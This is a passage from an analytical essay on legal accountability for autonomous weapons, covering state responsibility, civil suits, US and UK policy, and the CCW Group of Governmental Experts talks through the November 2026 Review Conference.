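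A state might also plead force majeure. Under the Commission's Article 23, conduct is not wrongful if an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, made it materially impossible to comply. A software failure may be unforeseen, and the government will say that the failure was beyond its control. But the article excludes the plea if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation, or if the state assumed the risk of it. A government that builds a weapon to act on its own, and launches that weapon on a road, has normally done both. The plea is more likely to succeed if an enemy broke through sound security and took over the weapon, but the state would still have to explain why it could not have shut the weapon down.

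Enforcement is the weak point of this route. International courts need the state's consent to hear a case, and the International Court of Justice held in 2012 that states keep their immunity in foreign courts even for grave violations by their armed forces in war. Victims usually depend on their own government to press a claim. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, Iran sued, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

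### The civil route

The families could win damages in a civil action without proving a crime. They would have to show a defect or negligence and a causal link to the deaths if they sued the manufacturer, or a breach of a duty owed to them if they sued the army. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial, but the evidence is classified software held by the defendants.

In the United States, a court can dismiss this kind of lawsuit before examining the evidence. Relatives of passengers on the same airliner sued the government and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because it held that the law did not allow such suits over combat. The US Supreme Court had already decided in 1988 that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment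 met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. A manufacturer of autonomous weapons that follows its contract and reports its test failures would therefore have a strong defence.

### Proposed remedies

Weizmann and Costas Trascasas discuss several ways to make responsibility easier to establish. One is for a named person to accept responsibility before the weapon is used. This gives investigators a starting point and may make the person more careful, but it does not prove intent. A court that convicted the person of murdering bus passengers because they had signed would be punishing them for deaths they neither wanted nor foresaw.

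Another proposal is to split responsibility among the programmer, the manufacturer and the commander, as civil courts routinely do when they divide damages. The objection is that sharing weakens responsibility, because each person can point to the others and none bears enough of it to be deterred. The idea hardly works in criminal law, because several people's minor carelessness cannot be added together to make an intent to kill.

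Standards of due diligence are more promising. States could specify what a developer must test and what a commander must check, and punish those who fail to do so. The Pentagon's Directive already requires those who authorise or operate such weapons to act with "appropriate care", and Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that the 2023 revision kept this duty. In the bus example, a military court could convict the officer of neglecting a duty to check civilian traffic without ruling that the attack was a war crime. The penalty would be lighter and the charge would not cover the deaths, which many families would find inadequate.

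Recording devices would help every route to establishing responsibility. A log could show what the sensors detected, which target profile the system matched and what the operator knew at launch. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac treat the ability to trace a weapon's effects back to people as a condition of lawful use. But a log may show that the software classified a bus as a lorry with 97 per cent confidence without showing why. The army also controls the log, so somebody outside the chain of command would need a right to see it.

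### Would a ban on uncontrolled weapons close the gap?

Weizmann and Costas Trascasas overstate their case when they suggest that prohibiting weapons that are neither foreseeable nor under effective human control "would remove any accountability gap". The officer in the example could have predicted the system's general behaviour from its test results and limited it to one road for one hour, so the system would pass a reasonable version of the test. Yet the prosecutor still could not show intent, the courts would still grant immunity, and the manufacturer would still have its contract.

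The term "effective human control" is also ambiguous. If it requires the power to stop the weapon, the ban covers every weapon the briefing defines as autonomous, because that definition excludes weapons with an override. If limits set before launch are enough, many autonomous weapons remain lawful, and fault remains difficult to prove when they go wrong.

When an ordinary missile's guidance fails and civilians die, often nobody goes to prison, and few lawyers call this a gap peculiar to missiles. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a ban on unpredictable and uncontrolled weapons would remove the extra uncertainty that autonomy adds. Those who launched the weapons still allowed could no longer say that nobody could have known what the weapon would do.

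Five months after the briefing, Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) presented the lack of accountability as a reason for a complete ban. JURIST's *HRW concerned over accountability for fully autonomous weapons* (2015) quotes its conclusion that "neither criminal law nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability" for individuals involved in using the weapons. Harvard Law School, whose human rights clinic co-published the report, stressed that this would mean no deterrence of future crimes and no retribution for victims.

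The report addressed personal accountability, so it is a weaker answer to anyone who relies on state responsibility. When a state's forces cause unlawful harm, at least the state is always responsible. Human Rights Watch can fairly respond that a state cannot go to prison and seldom pays compensation. Schmitt and Thurnher's argument that people still program and launch these machines is also a partial reply, though it was two years old by then and does not cover honest mistakes. Neither side's case depends on how good the technology becomes. With better recognition, fewer bus passengers would die, but each remaining death would be harder to blame on anyone because the officer would have had better grounds for trusting the system.

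### Present US and UK policy

The Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. The new version keeps both rounds of senior approval for weapons outside the exempt categories and requires a new review after a substantial modification. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, spoke of "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch criticised the new directive for keeping the waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous.

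Outsiders know little about how the process works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) cited a March 2019 Pentagon statement that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. By then the Directive was more than six years old, and its most demanding procedure had never been used. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that required it, or perhaps the exempt categories were broad enough to cover every weapon proposed.

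In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the 2023 version as the latest. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called the update pending on 24 July, and the deadline passed on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

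The American government is divided over the direction of change. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that the Pentagon has adopted a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and that it took coercive measures against Anthropic when the company refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. If suppliers can no longer set limits by contract, more depends on the government's own lawyers. The Senate's defence bill, by contrast, would write some of the Directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, though it does not say what human judgement over such weapons would involve.

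Britain must carry out Article 36 reviews because it is a party to Additional Protocol I. Its Ministry of Defence described the procedure in a public booklet in 2016 but does not publish the results. British doctrine of 2011, repeated in 2017, reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, a definition so demanding that the government could reject autonomous weapons while buying very capable ones. The ministry's 2022 policy on military AI instead rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement may come at stages other than the strike, including when the weapon is designed and when its limits are set. In 2024 the government declined a House of Lords committee's request to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon.

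## Later use of the briefing and the Geneva talks, 2015 to November 2026

The briefing closes with two paragraphs instead of a list of recommendations. In them, Weizmann and Costas Trascasas argue that nobody should use autonomous weapons "unless and until they demonstrably comply with international law". They accept that some uses may be lawful in settings where little changes and few civilians are present. They also want rigorous reviews, reliable accountability and attention to ethics as well as law.

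This amounts to a conditional prohibition, but no one is named to decide whether the condition has been met. The word "demonstrably" places the burden of proof on the government that wants the weapon. Since weapons reviews are internal and mostly secret, that government could meet the burden by convincing its own lawyers. The two paragraphs also do not require a new treaty, and whether to have one became the main dispute in the talks that followed.

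The briefing also reports a three-tier proposal by Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, who opposed a ban. Weizmann and Costas Trascasas do not adopt the proposal, so quoting it as the Academy's advice would be a mistake.

### Traces of the briefing in later work

It is hard to establish who relied on the briefing, No. 8 in the Academy's series. The Academy lists it beside its successor, Briefing No. 9, on the project page *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Humanitarian and Human Rights Law*. But the Academy based a side event for the diplomats negotiating in Geneva on No. 9 and on *War-Algorithm Accountability*, a 2016 Harvard Law School study. There is no good evidence that any delegation cited No. 8 in the talks, or that it changed a government's position.

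Similar wording in later diplomatic texts does not show that the briefing influenced them. In September 2026, for example, states agreed to limit how long and over what area autonomous weapons operate. Weizmann and Costas Trascasas had discussed such limits in 2014, but Boothby had already proposed confining the weapons to certain places and periods, and the ICRC, which has far better access to delegates, has also pressed for such limits.

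### Briefing No. 9 and human rights law

Maya Brehm wrote Briefing No. 9, *Defending the Boundary*, which the Academy published in May 2017. The 2014 briefing had treated human rights mainly as a limit on policing. Brehm considered human rights law alongside IHL throughout, and drew on court cases about other weapons and other autonomous systems. According to the Geneva Academy, the study examines who or what may be targeted with force, where and when, and what procedures the law requires when planning an operation, during it and afterwards.

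The 1995 case *McCann v. United Kingdom* shows why planning and aftermath matter. British soldiers had shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar, believing that the three were about to set off a bomb, but there was no detonator. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers' belief was honest and did not fault their actions. It still held, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life because of how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. The same reasoning could apply to a government whose autonomous weapon mistook a bus for a lorry, even if no officer had a guilty mind.

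Human rights law also requires states to investigate when their agents kill, and in Europe victims' families can bring a case without their government's backing once they have tried the national courts. However, the United States disputes that its main human rights treaty binds it abroad, and the European Court of Human Rights has been inconsistent on whether its jurisdiction covers bombing in active combat in another country.

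The Academy returned to the subject in August 2024 with Leif Monnett's *Sending Up a Flare*, on the risk that autonomous weapons will spread to more states and to armed groups. The 2014 briefing's approach is hard to apply to armed groups because no treaty requires them to review their weapons.

### From informal meetings to an agreed text

After the May 2014 meeting, CCW states held two further informal meetings of experts, in 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Their Fifth Review Conference in December 2016 set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to every CCW state.

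The GGE first met in 2017 and soon disagreed about its subject. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recorded that Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland opposed efforts to confine the talks to future technologies. Brazil and Ireland also objected to the word "lethal", but it stayed. Their objection had merit, because the rules on attacks protect people from injury and civilian objects from damage, whether or not anybody dies.

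In 2019 CCW states endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. At the Sixth Review Conference in 2021, they could not agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 they asked the GGE to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", wording that let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* noted that this was the group's first three-year mandate. The states hoped for a result before the end of 2025. Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the work.

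The 2025 target passed without a final text, although support for negotiations was growing. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The UN General Assembly then asked CCW states to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

The GGE works by consensus, and SIPRI noted that one of the most common criticisms of the group is that this has let some participants block progress. On 4 September 2026, the last day of the group's final session, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats were unsure whether there would be any agreement. According to a UN transcript, the chair later told a preparatory committee that the group had nevertheless adopted its report that day.

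日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from a Japanese news site, gives the fullest account of what the group agreed. The group agreed that states should operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command and that responsibility cannot pass to the machine. States should set appropriate limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area, and be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine too readily.

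Most of this restates existing duties, and the word "appropriate" lets each government set its own limits. The ICRC complained in a paper for the Review Conference that the group had confirmed general principles without agreeing on the content of any prohibition or restriction. It said a ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had broad support but was dropped from the final text.

### The ship's gun in 2014 and in 2026

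The GGE also agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which it calls a characterization rather than a definition. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The GGE describes such a system as one or more weapons combined with technological components, all "operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

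Weizmann and Costas Trascasas exclude the warship's anti-missile gun from their class of autonomous weapon systems because a sailor can stop it. Under the 2026 wording, coverage depends on whether the gun can complete an engagement without the sailor intervening. In automatic mode it can, since a sailor who could stop the gun but doesn't has not intervened. The wording therefore appears to cover the gun.

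The gun might be excluded on two grounds. The first is that shooting down a missile kills nobody, but the test concerns what the system can do, and a gun that can hit a missile can usually hit a crewed aircraft too. 日本時事新聞 describes the second, an exclusion for cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the moment of attack. The sailor who switched the gun to automatic chose neither, since the missile had not yet appeared.

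The GGE advises that states should be able to stop these weapons where feasible. That advice makes sense only with this wider class, because under the 2014 definition a weapon that a state could stop would fall outside the rules. The 2026 text avoids this problem and is much closer to the Pentagon's definition.

Sari calls the GGE's report a breakthrough but the characterization only a mixed success. One complaint is about the phrase "operating together", which replaced "functionally integrated combination" from a December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Under the earlier wording, Sari argues, a component counted as part of the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The chair maintained that the new phrase has the same meaning. Sari doubts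 this, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, a computer may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Nobody could then say in advance which combination is the weapon.

The word "capable" widens the class further. Read literally, it could include a sensor or an analysis program merely because it might contribute to an attack by an autonomous weapon. Sari points out that such equipment might then need an Article 36 review even though it is not itself a weapon, and that it is unclear whether states intended this.

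The risk to Article 36 reviews is real but probably smaller than the literal reading implies. The duty to review comes from Additional Protocol I, and a description agreed by a different group of states under a different treaty does not change what "weapon, means or method of warfare" means there. Because the description excludes attacks in which people choose the target and the time, it should also exclude most software that only advises a commander. SIPRI had concluded that an earlier draft would not cover such decision-support systems. A program that sends targets straight to a weapon, with no one deciding in between, is a harder case. A reviewer has good reason to examine that program whatever the GGE calls it, because how well the weapon distinguishes a tank from a bus may depend on it.

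### The treaty's supporters and opponents

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. By then the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW states to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The 163 states voted for negotiating an instrument, but fewer supported a binding one. About 100 countries backed binding rules at the conference, according to the Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026). The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 at the halfway point, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

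Seven of these countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a new CCW protocol drafted within a year. They argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating, instead of repeating the same discussions. This was a reasonable complaint after twelve years of meetings, but the CCW decides by consensus, and a short deadline does not make states agree.

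The United States proposed a non-binding document. In its working paper, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, it argued that states could apply such a document without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

The first argument has some force because treaties are slow to amend, but governments can drop a non-binding commitment as easily as they can update it. The claim that no new limits are needed depends on whether existing law already answers the difficult questions, and it does not answer several of them. Lawyers still dispute when an attack begins and how far in advance a commander may judge proportionality. A state could provide the demonstration of compliance that Weizmann and Costas Trascasas asked for by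 choosing the most convenient answer to each question.

The ICRC wants a treaty with two prohibitions and a set of restrictions, a scheme it first put forward in 2021. One prohibition would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, and the other would cover those that target people. For the rest, the treaty would limit:

- the targets, to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars;
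- the duration, area and scale of use;
- the situations of use, to places without civilians or civilian objects;
- the human role, by requiring supervision and the ability to intervene in time.

The ICRC's position would normally allow the ship's gun but ban a weapon that hunted for individual soldiers, even if tests showed that it recognised surrender better than people do. This goes beyond the 2014 briefing, whose "unless and until" leaves room for better technology to make a weapon acceptable. The ICRC's case is partly ethical, because it does not want a machine to turn a sensor reading into a decision to kill a person. Somebody who cares only about the number of civilian deaths has less reason to accept that ban, at least if the machines become reliable enough.

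### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

At the start of the conference, Russia objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Farge. The states never adopted an agenda. On the third day, the ICRC warned the states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

The most detailed account of the bargaining is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and some of the account rests on what delegates said in the corridors. A clear majority had supported a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the mandate's main terms were all in brackets, meaning states had not agreed on them. Friday's text referred first to a "framework protocol" and then to an instrument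 with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still called for states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by 3.30 neither was in the text.

The remaining mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, and Reuters reported the same outcome. The 2028 deadline matches the one in the proposal for a binding protocol that most states had backed, but the meeting time is what the United States wanted.

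| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of CCW states | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

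The GGE will thus have 20 days over two years, fewer than the seven states had wanted for 2027 alone. It is to specify how the principles of IHL apply to these weapons and consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. According to 日本時事新聞, which used the adopted final document, the group must also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. That recommendation also needs consensus, so the United States or Russia can block it.

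The change of verb may matter less than the night's quarrel suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, acting on a Russian-sponsored proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the treaty in 2024. But that committee was told from the start to write a convention. The GGE has no such instruction, which is a more serious weakness than the choice of verb. Still, the GGE now has to write an instrument, whereas its previous task was only to collect elements for one.

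Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called the result a significant achievement, though Nakamitsu conceded that it might fall short. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and regretted the lack of a clear, immediate mandate to negotiate. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

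Some observers want the treaty's supporters to leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves, as states did for the mine ban of 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty of 2008. No single government could then block a text. Japan argued for staying in the CCW in a 2024 submission to the UN, saying that rules need the participation of the states with the most advanced technology. A CCW protocol would not guarantee their participation either, because it would bind only the states that join it. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the two earlier treaties, and all three would probably stay out of another made the same way.
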